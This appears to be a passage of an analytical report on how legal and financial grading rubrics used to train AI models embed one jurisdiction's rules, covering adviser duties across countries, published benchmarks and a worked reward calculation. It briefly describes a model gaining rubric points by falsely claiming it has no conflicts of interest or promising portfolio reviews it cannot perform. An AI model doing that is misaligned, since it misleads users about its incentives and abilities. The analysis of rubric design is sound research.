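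Parliament adopted a separate regulation on the information sheets that accompany investment products, and the rejected directive is now with the governments, according to the EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026). MiFID II's existing tests therefore still apply. A lawyer could easily think they no longer do, because Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (June 2026) is subtitled "What's in the final rules?" A criterion based on that paper would deduct points from a Frankfurt adviser for skipping a comparison that no law in force requires.

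### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has banned fund commissions on new advice to retail clients since the end of 2012. Instead, the client agrees a charge with the adviser and pays it directly or out of the investment. An adviser can recommend fund A only in a version that pays no commission, which often has a lower fee. The British suitability rules, which derive from MiFID II, still require the adviser to consider whether a cheaper equivalent would meet the client's needs.

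Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, has also applied its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes avoiding foreseeable harm and charging a reasonable price for what the customer gets. Both the adviser and the fund's manager therefore have to justify the 1.5%. Under the FCA's guidance, the Consumer Duty does not make a firm a fiduciary if it was not one already.

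In April 2026 the UK added a service called targeted support. It lets an authorised firm make a ready-made suggestion to a group of customers with something in common, such as large cash savings they won't need for ten years, without examining each person's full circumstances. The criterion "Asks about her income, debts and family before suggesting a fund" is sound for full personal advice in the UK, but targeted support is meant to let firms help without asking all those questions.

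Australia's Corporations Act requires anyone who gives personal advice to a retail client to act in the client's best interests, to give only advice that is appropriate for the client, and to put the client's interests ahead of their own when the two conflict. An adviser can show compliance with the best-interests duty by following a checklist in the Act, which includes steps such as making reasonable enquiries and investigating suitable products. In 2023 the government announced that it would remove the checklist, so a rubric criterion that credits each step may become outdated before the duty does. A separate ban on conflicted payments has stopped advisers from accepting commissions like fund A's since July 2013.

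### One question, seven criteria

Suppose the adviser asks a model, "Both funds fit my client. Can I recommend fund A?" The table shows what each set of rules requires and what a professional trained under it might write.

| Rules | What a recommendation of A requires | Likely criterion |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111, for a business client | A reasonable belief that A suits the client | States that the broker may recommend A because it fits the client's risk profile |
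| Regulation Best Interest | A reason in the customer's interest, a look at the firm's alternatives, and written disclosure | States that the broker must consider the other funds the firm offers and disclose the commission |
| US Advisers Act | A benefit that outweighs the cost, and informed consent to any conflict that remains | States that the adviser needs a benefit that outweighs A's cost, and her informed consent to the commission |
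| Massachusetts broker rule | A choice that the commission does not influence | States that disclosing the commission is not enough |
| MiFID II, for a German adviser who is not independent | A check on cheaper equivalents, and a commission that improves the service | States that the adviser must be able to explain why an equivalent, cheaper fund would not do |
| United Kingdom | Suitability, fair value, and no commission | States that the adviser may not accept A's commission |
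| Australia | The client's interests first, and no commission | States that the adviser must refuse A's commission and put the client's interests first |

The rules differ more on payment than on cost. All except Rule 2111 make it hard to justify fund A without some benefit to the client, and none simply requires the cheapest fund. The criterion "States that fund A would leave her about 17,000 worse off" would therefore be useful under all seven rules, but "Recommends the cheapest fund" would misstate them all, even though it leads to the better fund here.

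A rubric that gives most of its points to the rule about payment can penalize correct answers for other jurisdictions. If a rubric for a London adviser gives 10 points for stating that the adviser may not accept the commission and 5 for calculating the 17,000, a correct answer for a broker in Dallas can earn only the 5, much as the Florida answer lost points under the Californian rubric.

Applying the stricter British rule in Dallas does mostly little harm when a broker asks the question, since a broker who follows it only gives up some income. It can do more harm when a client asks whether her adviser could be earning money from fund A. The British rule isn't enforced in Dallas, so her broker may well be receiving such a payment. A model that had learned that rule might tell her that the law forbids the payment, and she would then stop asking about it.

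Defenders of commissions would also point out that the example leaves out the cost of advice, which fund A's fee partly covers. If an adviser in London recommends fund B and charges the client 0.75% a year, her money grows by 3.95% a year and she ends with about 147,000, not 158,000. At a charge of 1.2% a year she does no better than with fund A. Commissions may also bring advice to people with small savings who would never agree to pay a separate bill. The conflict of interest remains, because a commission gives the adviser a reason to favour fund A and a direct charge doesn't, but these points mean that a fair criterion should require a statement of the total cost to the client, including the cost of the advice.

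### Do these duties apply to a chatbot?

A brokerage or advisory firm that uses a language model to write recommendations owes the same duties as before. Regulation Best Interest applies to the firm's recommendations however it produces them. The case is harder when someone consults a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT directly, with no licensed firm involved.

Regulation Best Interest would not cover a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, because the rule binds only brokers and the people who work for them. The Advisers Act is less clear. It covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, which arguably includes such a company. But in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter was not an adviser, in part because his advice was impersonal. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC declined to address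 how far the Act applies to different types of impersonal advice. An SEC rule defines such advice as services that "do not purport to meet the objectives or needs of specific individuals".

A chatbot that publishes the same list of popular funds to everyone looks like the newsletter, while one that asks a client about her age, savings and plans and then tells her to buy fund B looks more like an adviser. The SEC reasons similarly that the more a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation. European law also limits "investment advice" to personal recommendations, which must be presented as suitable for the client or based on her circumstances. Australian law defines personal advice in much the same way.

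Good financial rubrics reward a model for asking about the client's circumstances and adapting its answer to them, but this tailoring also makes the advice more likely to be regulated. A company that wants to avoid being covered by the Advisers Act therefore has a reason to reward vaguer answers.

Regulators have mostly responded by warning users. In March 2025, ESMA told retail investors to be careful with publicly available AI tools, which financial regulators do not authorise or supervise as advisers. In November 2025, after the consumer group Which? found errors in chatbots' answers about money, the FCA pointed out that users of general-purpose tools have no access to the UK's financial ombudsman or compensation scheme. These statements describe how the tools work today and do not settle whether a company would need a licence to deliberately offer personal investment recommendations through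 a chatbot.

New rules have been slower to arrive. In 2023 the SEC proposed making brokers and advisers neutralise conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services. The same month, a House of Commons committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer-protection rules apply when firms use AI. That guidance would be for authorised firms, and the companies behind general-purpose chatbots are usually not authorised.

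### Rewarding a model for a duty it does not owe

A rubric can train a model to act as if it had a professional duty, even if it has none. There is a good case for doing this, because the duties grew out of long experience of how advice goes wrong, and a client who loses 17,000 to fees is just as badly off whether a chatbot or a broker suggested the fund. Much of the duty of care is easy to turn into criteria. For example, a judge model can check whether an answer includes a comparison of fees, a question about when the client will need the money and an explanation of the risks.

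The duty of loyalty is hard to turn into a rubric criterion for a model. A human adviser who discloses a commission is reporting a fact about her own pay. If a rubric gives points to any answer that "discloses conflicts of interest", a model can get them by writing that it has none, even though the company behind it may have advertising deals with fund managers that the model has no information about. Similarly, a monitoring criterion copied from the Advisers Act might reward the sentence "I will review your portfolio every quarter", a promise most chatbots could not keep after the conversation ends.

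The criteria also cannot give a client recourse after bad advice. A client of a regulated adviser may be able to complain to an ombudsman, claim compensation or sue, and she may assume that she has the same protection when a chatbot adopts the adviser's language. A careful rubric would therefore reward the conduct expected of an adviser but penalise any claim to be one. It could give points for a fair comparison of the two funds and deduct them for the statement "As your fiduciary, I recommend fund B".

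Rubric writers also have to decide which duty the model should imitate, because no authority has decided this for general-purpose chatbots. Legislatures and regulators have decided it for human advisers, often after long disputes. Australia and the UK banned commissions, the United States did not, and the European Parliament rejected a compromise by 14 votes. If the user is an adviser, the model can look for the duty that binds her. If the user is an ordinary saver, the safest criteria are those the regimes agree on, such as showing her the total cost and explaining any reason to pay more.

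### Studies of models' investment advice

Few studies vary the user's country. The most direct is *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), by Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and colleagues. They asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in home country, attitude to risk, experience, gender and interest in sustainable investments. The models generally adjusted the portfolios to the investors, larger models more so. Some results suggested that the models, like human investors, have a home bias, meaning they put too much money into the investor's own country.

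That result shows that stating a country can change which assets a model recommends. It does not show whether the model would also apply that country's rules on commissions and cheaper alternatives, because the researchers graded portfolios, not compliance with an adviser's legal duties.

*Biased Echoes* (Philipp Winder and colleagues, 2025) is also relevant to the choice between the two funds. It compared models' investment suggestions with index-fund benchmarks. The suggested portfolios were more concentrated in particular countries and industries, relied more on actively managed investments and had higher costs. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked. The models earned no commission, so the conflict of interest that adviser rules target cannot explain the higher costs. Banning or disclosing commissions would not have helped, but a criterion requiring models to state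 the total cost might.

The Which? test shows that AI models can miss a local rule. It put 40 questions to six AI tools, including one about how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The limit was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not notice the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. The questions concerned only British savers, and the models tested in all three studies now have successors. A comparison across countries would need to give a current model the same two funds, place the adviser in Dallas, Frankfurt, London or Sydney, and check whether the answer about the commission changes.

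## Who writes legal and financial criteria, and for which jurisdictions

Lawyers and financial advisers mostly know the rules of the place where they trained. If most criteria writers qualified in one country, their criteria will tend to follow that country's rules, even when the questions mention other places. Most training rubrics are private, so the evidence about who writes them comes mainly from published tests.

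### Seven sets of expert criteria

PRBench, the source of the New Hampshire wiretapping task, is the largest of the English-language sets. Akyürek and colleagues built it at Scale AI, the data company that also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, and Anisha Gunjal worked on both projects. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce data for AI developers, has made three tests. APEX, from Bencheck and colleagues, covers everyday tasks in law, banking, consulting and medicine. *APEX-Agents*, from Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), tests models on longer projects that use files and office software. APEX-Accounting, from Benchek and colleagues, covers bookkeeping.

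*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, collects criteria for long reports in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. The other two sets concern Chinese law. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks based on the work of Chinese law firms, and *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines real requests for legal advice with exam questions.

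| Set | Tasks | Criteria | Writers | Writers' country | Language | Law or rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 600 finance, 500 law | 19,356 | 182, with a law degree, or a finance qualification or experience | – | English | 114 countries and dependencies, 47 US jurisdictions |
| APEX | 100 banking, 100 law | about 2,600 | 137, with over 7 years' experience on average | – | English | – |
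| APEX-Agents | 160 banking, 160 law | about 1,200 | 256, with 12.9 years' experience on average | – | English | – |
| APEX-Accounting | 160 accounting | about 2,200 | 42, with a median of 11 years' experience | – | English | US accounting rules |
| ProfBench | 80, of which 20 finance | about 2,450 | 38, with a doctorate, an MBA or a related degree and experience | Eight countries | English | – |
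| PLawBench | 850 law | about 12,500 | 39 who passed China's legal qualification exam | Qualified in China | Chinese | China |
| LexRubric | 649 law | 12,337 | Lawyers and doctoral students who passed the same exam | Qualified in China | Chinese | China |

A dash means the main description of the writers or tasks gives no country. The task and criteria counts for APEX and APEX-Agents exclude their other subjects, but the writer counts include them.

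Only the two Chinese sets link the people who wrote the criteria to the law the criteria apply. Together they contain about 24,800 criteria, compared with about 11,200 legal criteria in PRBench, APEX and APEX-Agents combined. The comparison is rough, because one PLawBench item can bundle several requirements that LexRubric would list separately, but it shows that published legal criteria can be concentrated in China as well as in the United States.

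### PRBench's 114 countries

Every writer of PRBench's legal tasks has a JD (the standard American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. The finance writers have a master's degree, at least six years' experience or the CFA, an international qualification for investment professionals. Scale AI checked their CVs and tested them before they started. It asked for questions that they or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam-style ones. About half of the legal questions (47%) are written from the point of view of a non-lawyer, and 26% of the finance questions from that of a non-expert.

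For each task, the writer listed 10 to 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law. About 30% of the tasks are conversations in which the writer builds up the facts over several turns with a model. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper by Akyürek and colleagues in July 2026, and Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* still uses its legal tasks to rank models, including some from autumn 2026. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, scores about 62%, up from 50% for the best model in the original paper.

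Scale Labs calls the set's global scope "unprecedented", based on an automatic classification of the questions that found 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories. A place is counted if it appears at least once. Akyürek and colleagues show the distribution on two shaded maps but do not give any country's share in the text.

The total numbers of tasks and countries don't show how the tasks are distributed. If each of the 1,100 tasks concerned one country, an even spread would give each of the 114 countries nine or ten tasks. But the United States could also have 987 tasks, or about 90%, and the other 113 countries one each. Both extremes are unlikely. The tasks are public, so a researcher could count the tasks for each country, and should do so separately for law and finance.

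The examples that Akyürek and colleagues use to explain their categories come from several countries, many from the United States. The American ones cover whether New York overtime law governs remote staff, how to stay eligible for contracts with Medicaid (the American health programme for people on low incomes), and whether to elect LIFO (last-in, first-out) inventory accounting for tax reporting. Others concern European data protection and international accounting standards. The examples are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often each jurisdiction appears overall.

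Scale AI encouraged writers to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered, both to test reasoning about particular jurisdictions and to make the criteria less subjective. Hints also help distinguish a model that ignores a known location from one that guesses wrongly.

A task can indicate its jurisdiction without naming a country. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways to grade legal work, includes a task to summarise how the Anti-Kickback Statute defines "remuneration" and how it might apply to a client's patient-assistance programme. Any health lawyer would recognise the statute as the American federal law against paying for referrals. Similarly, a question about a "motion to dismiss" probably concerns an American court case.

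Hints about jurisdiction make criteria fairer, since a writer can hardly expect a model to give the right answer without them. But if most questions in a set contain a hint, the set gives little evidence about how models respond to users who give none, such as the mother asking about her daughter's membership.

### Where a question is set and where its writer is licensed

The figure of 114 countries refers to the questions, not to the people who wrote them. For example, a tax lawyer in Chicago might ask what an American company should do before opening a subsidiary in Lisbon. A classifier might well label the question "Portugal", but the lawyer's criteria could mostly concern what the company must report to the American tax authorities. The task would then count towards the 114 countries even though its rubric contained little Portuguese law.

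It would be hard to match every question with a local writer. The 182 writers worked in two professions and produced about six tasks each, and they would have had to include someone qualified in each of the 114 places. That is possible, but the team would probably have mentioned it. Akyürek and colleagues say that writers contributed only on topics that matched their expertise. However, employment law and corporate tax differ between jurisdictions, so an expert on American employment law would need to learn a lot about German law before advising someone in Berlin.

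The writers' qualifications don't establish which jurisdiction their criteria apply to either. A Portuguese lawyer who earned a JD in New York might know both legal systems well. Finance credentials are even less informative, because the CFA exam is the same worldwide and does not license anyone to advise clients. A CFA charterholder might know the US Regulation Best Interest thoroughly but never have applied the EU's MiFID II.

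Some finance questions need no local knowledge. A rise in interest rates affects the price of a bond the same way in Lisbon and Chicago, so a good analyst from anywhere could write the criteria. The writer's background matters more for tax, disclosure, commissions and accounting. PRBench's definition of financial accuracy accepts answers that generally align with either US or international accounting standards. Those standards differ on LIFO inventory accounting, so a criterion that involves it has to specify which standard applies.

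All of PRBench's user turns and ProfBench's questions are in English, which further limits who can contribute. A lawyer from São Paulo can take part only by describing Brazilian law in English. The resulting questions may resemble those of a foreign investor more than those of a local tenant, who would ask in Portuguese. This is a guess about selection, but someone could check it against the public tasks.

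### Did the second expert know the law?

To check PRBench's rubrics, a second expert in the field reviewed and edited each task, a program checked whether the criteria followed the drafting rules, and staff read a random subset. In a follow-up study, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and briefly explained each choice. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

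This is good evidence that the criteria were not written carelessly, but if the rate applies to all 19,356 criteria, the experts rejected about 1,180 of them. Akyürek and colleagues separately measured whether judge models apply the criteria as people do, which does not test whether the criteria are right.

Whether the 93.9% covers local law depends on who the reviewers were. The paper calls them subject-matter experts but does not report where they were licensed. A reviewer from Munich would reject the criterion "States that the girl can cancel the contract herself" for a Munich family. A reviewer from Los Angeles might look up the German rule, or might click "agree" because the criterion matches what they learned at law school.

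An overall agreement rate can also hide lower agreement in some jurisdictions. Suppose nine tenths of the criteria covered the jurisdictions the reviewers knew best. If the reviewers agreed with 95% of those criteria and only 84% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 93.9%. Even a high rate for the remaining tenth would be weak evidence that the criteria are correct, because reviewers who don't know a country's law may give the writer the benefit of the doubt. A breakdown by jurisdiction would therefore help only if the reviewers' qualifications were reported with it.

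Vidgen and colleagues had experts complete 96 of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents from scratch, choosing experts who had not worked on those tasks. The team found a minor problem with the question, rubric or other details in 10% of the 96, and then corrected similar problems elsewhere in the set. This is a stronger test than asking a second expert to agree with the first, because the second expert has to reach an answer instead of approving someone else's. It works for a question about Spanish law only if the second expert knows Spanish law.

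Wang and colleagues report that reviewers marked 41.4% of ProfBench's draft criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The figure covers science as well as finance, and it reflects drafting in progress, so it isn't an error rate. Still, it suggests that a well-qualified professional's first draft often needs work even before anyone considers a second jurisdiction.

Three legal experts worked in turn on each question in LexRubric. Chen and colleagues then had three Qwen models of different sizes answer the questions, and flagged rubrics that scored a smaller model clearly above a larger one. An AI tool helped draft the repairs, which experts approved, and the team dropped questions that still failed to separate good answers from bad. This test can find vague criteria, but it could miss a legal mistake in a rubric if the largest model makes the same mistake. The experts' qualifications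 matter more for catching those mistakes. Everyone who wrote or reviewed a rubric had passed the Chinese exam, so reviewers could judge the law as well as the drafting.

This kind of check is fairly easy for a set that covers one jurisdiction. A set that covers 114 needs many more reviewers to give the same assurance, and it must record which reviewer checked which country's law.

### American jobs as a starting point

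Mercor describes the experts behind its tests by career but doesn't say where they qualified. The bankers in APEX-Agents include people who worked at Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, and the lawyers worked at Disney and other Fortune 500 companies. About half of APEX-Accounting's experts worked at one of the Big Four accounting firms. These employers have offices around the world, so a former Citigroup banker could have worked in New York, London or Mumbai.

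Other details of the tests also suggest an American starting point. Bencheck and colleagues call their legal job "big law associate", after the American nickname for the largest corporate law firms. Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals, including 92 lawyers and 58 financial analysts, about how they spend their time at work. They classified the respondents using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Two of the simulated banking projects include EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings.

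APEX-Accounting shows most clearly that tasks can be set in many places but still use one country's standards. Its invented companies vary in size, industry and geography, but all of them follow US accounting rules.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) was designed around the US economy. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. The finished test covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and matched them to the O*NET descriptions. Their former employers included the US Department of Justice and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, but also the British organizations Barclays and BBC News.

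Using a list of American occupations affects which work gets tested, even though some tasks, such as the ledger reconciliation that accountants do everywhere, don't depend on American law. In Germany and France, notaries are lawyers who prepare and certify sales of land, and ordinary families need them. Someone working from a ranking of American jobs by total pay is unlikely to write tasks for these notaries.

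GDPval's main scores also come without a rubric. Experts ranked work by models and people without being told which was which, usually taking more than an hour for each comparison. If a grader preferred a contract because it followed New York practice, that reason could appear only in the grader's written explanation. Rubrics have an advantage here, because a lawyer from another country can read a criterion and object to it.

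*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later adds to the same foundation 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI, each with a grading rubric. The tasks cover 36 more occupations from O*NET, an American catalogue of jobs, bringing the total to 80. The American catalogue can therefore guide the choice of tasks even when a different company writes them.

### Criteria from local lawyers

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, keeps its original test, BigLaw Bench, private. Harvey's *Introducing Big Law Bench Global* announces a global version that adds the United Kingdom, Australia and Spain. Local practitioners chose the tasks they considered valuable in their own jurisdictions, so they did not have to start from an American list.

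More than two dozen experts contributed, and Harvey's own legal researchers cross-reviewed the data for quality and for fit with customers' work. Checking for fit makes business sense, but it also means that coverage will probably depend on who buys Harvey's product. Countries with many large law firms are likely to get criteria before poorer countries do, and the criteria are likely to address the needs of those firms' commercial clients before those of tenants and employees.

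The Chinese datasets show how much a rubric can gain from covering a single jurisdiction. One PLawBench task concerns a couple who divorced to qualify to buy a home while keeping their public rental flat. They went on living together and later disputed a lottery win. Under the rubric, an answer should conclude that each of them owns half of the winnings, and that a separate payment of 250,000 yuan was compensation for a home and does not count towards that half. The rubric also gives five points for citing Article 308 of China's Civil Code. A lawyer from another jurisdiction could hardly have written this rubric, and it should not be used to grade an answer about a similar couple in Paris.

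Shi and colleagues took their material from published court judgments, records of consultations and difficult cases from leading Chinese law firms. Their 39 experts were lawyers and doctoral candidates, and 17 senior members of the group led the checking. Each item took about three hours. The researchers acknowledge that the set covers only Chinese law, but argue that realism requires this limit because legal practice depends so heavily on local rules. They hope to work with researchers in other countries to cover more legal systems.

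They also plan to use PLawBench in training. That matters beyond China because several of them belong to the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, which people use in many countries. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used one for their medical experiment in the United States. If Alibaba trained a future Qwen model on PLawBench's criteria without teaching it when Chinese law applies, a user in Brazil could get answers based on Chinese law, for the same reason that another model might give her answers based on American law.

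LexRubric has the same national focus but covers more of what ordinary people ask about. Chen and colleagues started with more than 50,000 real queries and chose 622 for experts to work on. The finished set has 92 questions about employment and social security and 23 about marriage, family and inheritance. Its writers follow a shared standard for questions that don't specify a jurisdiction, which is rare among these sets.

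### Whom data companies recruit

The companies' own published accounts of recruitment agree on what they look for. Mercor interviewed candidates for APEX for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the best to take a one- to two-hour test in writing questions and rubrics. Bencheck and colleagues prioritized people who had already labelled data for AI. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. NVIDIA had an outside vendor recruit for ProfBench and checked that each candidate passed a test in their subject.

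These steps select for expertise, clear writing and reliability, but they don't require a licence to practise in a particular jurisdiction. The omission is understandable for a test of spreadsheets but more serious for a test of legal advice.

Pay probably affects who applies as well. PYMNTS reported an advertisement offering $400 an hour for a civil-rights attorney, a speciality best known from American practice, but one advertisement cannot show where most writers work. Wang and colleagues report that ProfBench's vendor set pay by local standards, often above what the professionals would earn in a full-time job, which should make it easier to recruit outside rich countries. ProfBench's 38 writers came from eight countries, but that includes physicists and chemists, so the finance writers may have come from fewer.

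Recruitment also affects which areas of law the criteria cover. Corporate lawyers and investment bankers are likely to write about mergers, loan agreements and company valuations. Much of that work crosses borders, and the contracts often name their governing law. Tenancy, dismissal and divorce usually depend on local law, and people who ask a chatbot about them may not know to say where they live. A company could therefore recruit lawyers from ten countries and still have few criteria for the questions where users are most likely to leave out the jurisdiction.

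### What private rubrics leave unknown

Scale AI and Mercor serve the companies that train models, so their public tests probably resemble some of their private work. But a public test needs variety because researchers will judge it by its coverage, while a customer may order 5,000 tasks on American tax alone. Another may order German criteria from German lawyers because it wants to sell to German firms. Outsiders cannot tell how common either kind of order is.

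Even a full list of the writers' countries would not show how much each country's criteria influence training. A developer can use one set of criteria many times and another only once, so a country's share of the criteria can differ from its share of the rewards. The developer can also add a general criterion that rewards asking where the user lives, which might counteract many local ones. Nobody outside the company can see these choices, or whether a reviewer from the relevant country approved the criteria.

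Developers could disclose much of this without publishing their questions. For each criterion, they could record where the writer and reviewer qualified, which law the criterion applies, and whether the question names that law. Publishing only the totals by country would protect the writers' privacy and the developer's investment, and would still show, for example, how many criteria about Portugal came from someone who had practised there.

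## How training on one jurisdiction's criteria can change answers elsewhere

Training on American rubrics doesn't have to harm a model's answers to German questions, provided the model can tell which country a question comes from. Training changes how likely the model is to give a particular answer to a particular question. If every question names its country, only German rubrics score the answers to German questions, and GRPO, the training algorithm, compares those answers only with each other. The model can then learn both countries' rules, even with nine American rubrics for every German one.

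Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models for CROSSLEX, their test of Chinese, Californian and German law, in which the questions specify which laws to apply. Some of these models matched or beat much larger commercial ones, especially at citing the right sources. This suggests that a single model can learn several jurisdictions' rules and use the right ones when told which apply, though the study did not test rubric rewards.

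A model never fully separates jurisdictions, because the same parameters produce all its answers. The overlap often helps. *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) reports that a model predicted Swiss judgments better when its training data also included Indian cases. In *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026), training on German traffic law raised every model's score on Austrian traffic law, by 0.041 to 0.158. Most models gained less on Irish traffic law, and one got worse. Neither study used rubrics or counted how often a model applied the wrong country's rule.

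### When the questions look alike

Problems arise when questions don't name the country. Suppose an employee writes, "I've worked here for five years and my employer is letting me go. How much notice do I get?" If her contract doesn't mention notice, most American states require none. The legal minimum is five weeks in the United Kingdom and two months in Germany, ending on the last day of a month.

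Suppose American lawyers wrote 70% of the rubrics for questions like this one, British lawyers 20% and German lawyers 10%. All of them wrote in English with their own clients in mind, so no question names a country. Each rubric gives 10 points for its own country's rule and deducts 8 if the answer states a contrary rule without saying where it applies. If the answer says where a foreign rule applies, the rubric deducts only 3 points, for irrelevance.

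The model can't tell which rubric will score its answer, so training favours the answer with the highest average. For the flat American answer, "You get no notice", the average is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-8) = 4.6$$

The same calculation gives the other averages:

| Answer | US rubric (70%) | UK rubric (20%) | German rubric (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 10 | −8 | −8 | 4.6 |
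| "Five weeks" | −8 | 10 | −8 | −4.4 |
| "Two months" | −8 | −8 | 10 | −6.2 |
| All three rules, each with its country | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| "Under US law, none" | 10 | −3 | −3 | 6.1 |
| "Where do you work?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-country answer would help all three employees, but it scores lower than the flat American one. Although it states every rule correctly, each rubric deducts 6 points for the two rules it treats as irrelevant. If the deduction were below 2.7 points per rule, the three-country answer would score higher.

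The share of rubrics that are American matters just as much. If that share is q, the flat American answer earns 18q − 8 on average. This is more than asking where she works earns once q passes 44%, and more than the three-country answer earns once q passes two thirds. A modest majority of American rubrics can therefore be enough to train the model to give the American rule to everyone who doesn't name a country. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every rubric is correct for the clients its writer had in mind.

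Heavier penalties for a wrong flat answer would have a limited effect. The lowest weight PRBench allows for a criterion is −10, and with that penalty the flat American answer would still score 4.0, the same as the three-country answer and well above the clarifying question. The penalty would have to exceed 23 points for asking to score higher than the flat answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies a related problem in training on people's choices between answers. It uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as the country in this case. It proves that standard methods combine conflicting choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Rubric rewards instead add up weighted points, so the result depends on the size of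 each weight as well as the number of rubrics on each side. Both methods still produce a single ranking of answers for a mixed population.

The averages simplify real training in two ways. GRPO scores a group of answers with one rubric at a time and rescales the scores within the group, so the averages show the rough direction of training but not its strength. Training can also reinforce only answers that the model produces, so the three-country answer's average is irrelevant if the model never produces that answer.

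### Adding a criterion about jurisdiction

One remedy is to add a 2-point criterion to every rubric for naming the jurisdiction or asking for it. This raises the three-country answer to 6.0, above the unqualified American answer, which stays at 4.6. A response that only asks for the jurisdiction earns 2 points.

But "Under US law, none" also names a jurisdiction, so its score rises to 8.1, higher than all the others. Even if the judge model overlooked the words "under US law" and deducted the full 8 points under the British and German rubrics, this answer would earn 6.6, still more than 6.0. The remedy therefore teaches the model to label its answer as US law rather than to consider the law elsewhere.

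The label "under US law" helps somewhat, because it gives an employee in Berlin a reason to doubt that the answer applies to her, which the unqualified answer did not. A better criterion would credit only answers that say notice depends on the country or that ask where she works. The model could then earn 8.1 by giving the American rule and asking where she works, which is a reasonable reply if she can respond.

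Removing the deduction for correctly labelled foreign law has a larger effect. With that change and the better criterion, the three-country answer earns 12, and the answer giving the American rule with a question earns 9. Rubric writers who want to protect users abroad should therefore look first at what they penalize. The drawback is that a reader in Chicago gets two rules she doesn't need. Listing thirty countries would be absurd, but two extra sentences seem acceptable when a question has only a few likely jurisdictions.

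### Irrelevant law, authority and style

Published rubrics contain penalties of this kind. PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues, gives "The response discusses IRC Section 355" as an example of a negative criterion, for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. In its New Hampshire wiretapping task, an answer loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. Such penalties discourage padding, which helps lawyers who have to read the answers. They become harmful when the question leaves open which law is relevant, because answers are then scored as if the rubric writer's assumption about the user were a fact.

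The same task's rubric also rewards a comparison, giving 5 points for noting that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from Massachusetts's. PRBench also has a category of criteria for handling uncertainty, which covers asking follow-up questions and explaining how the law applies to different facts. How far PRBench-style rubrics would push a model towards one country therefore depends on how often writers use that category for jurisdiction and how much weight they give those criteria.

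Criteria about legal authority can teach a model a local habit even when no local rule appears in the answer. The New Hampshire rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals court decision. Across thousands of such tasks, a model could learn that a good legal answer cites an American-style precedent. Training on Chinese criteria could teach a different habit. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to score the searches a model makes while predicting criminal charges and sentences. The model can search statutes, precedents, sentencing guidelines and judicial interpretations, which are binding rules issued by China's highest court. Looking for a judicial interpretation is good practice in a Chinese case, but a model that did the same for a Canadian case would waste searches.

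Style can spread even more easily, because a style score may not depend on the question. Cai and colleagues calculate theirs from the answer alone, comparing it with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five features. These include the frequency of legal terms, sentence length (64.7 characters on average in the judgments) and the use of common word sequences. A Chinese-language answer about Singaporean law would score higher if its vocabulary were closer to that of a mainland court. Some of those terms stand for mainland legal concepts, so using them could change the legal content of the answer.

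The original model scored 3.08 out of 10 on a separate test of Chinese legal style. Fine-tuning on examples raised its score to 7.32, and reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the style scores raised it to 8.54. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the style also appeared in answers about other countries' law.

### How the judge model enforces a local rule

A judge model could in principle stop a local rule from spreading to answers where it may not apply. It may well have learned that German employees are entitled to notice, and could deny credit for "You get no notice" when the question names no country. Rubric designers deliberately prevent this by putting everything needed for scoring into the criterion, as PRBench requires. If the criterion is "States that the employer owes no notice", the judge model only has to check whether the answer includes that statement.

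The restriction makes sense because a judge model that relied on its own memory might apply the law of whichever country it assumes by default, and overrule a German lawyer's correct criterion. Self-contained criteria let the expert set the standard, but the grades then also depend on the expert's unstated assumptions.

Akyürek and colleagues measured how well judge models do this narrower job. Two experts and several models graded answers to 101 tasks, marking each criterion as present or absent. The table gives two measures of agreement. Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Macro F1 measures how well one grader's marks match another's, averaged over the "present" and "absent" labels, and has a maximum of 1.

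| Grader | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
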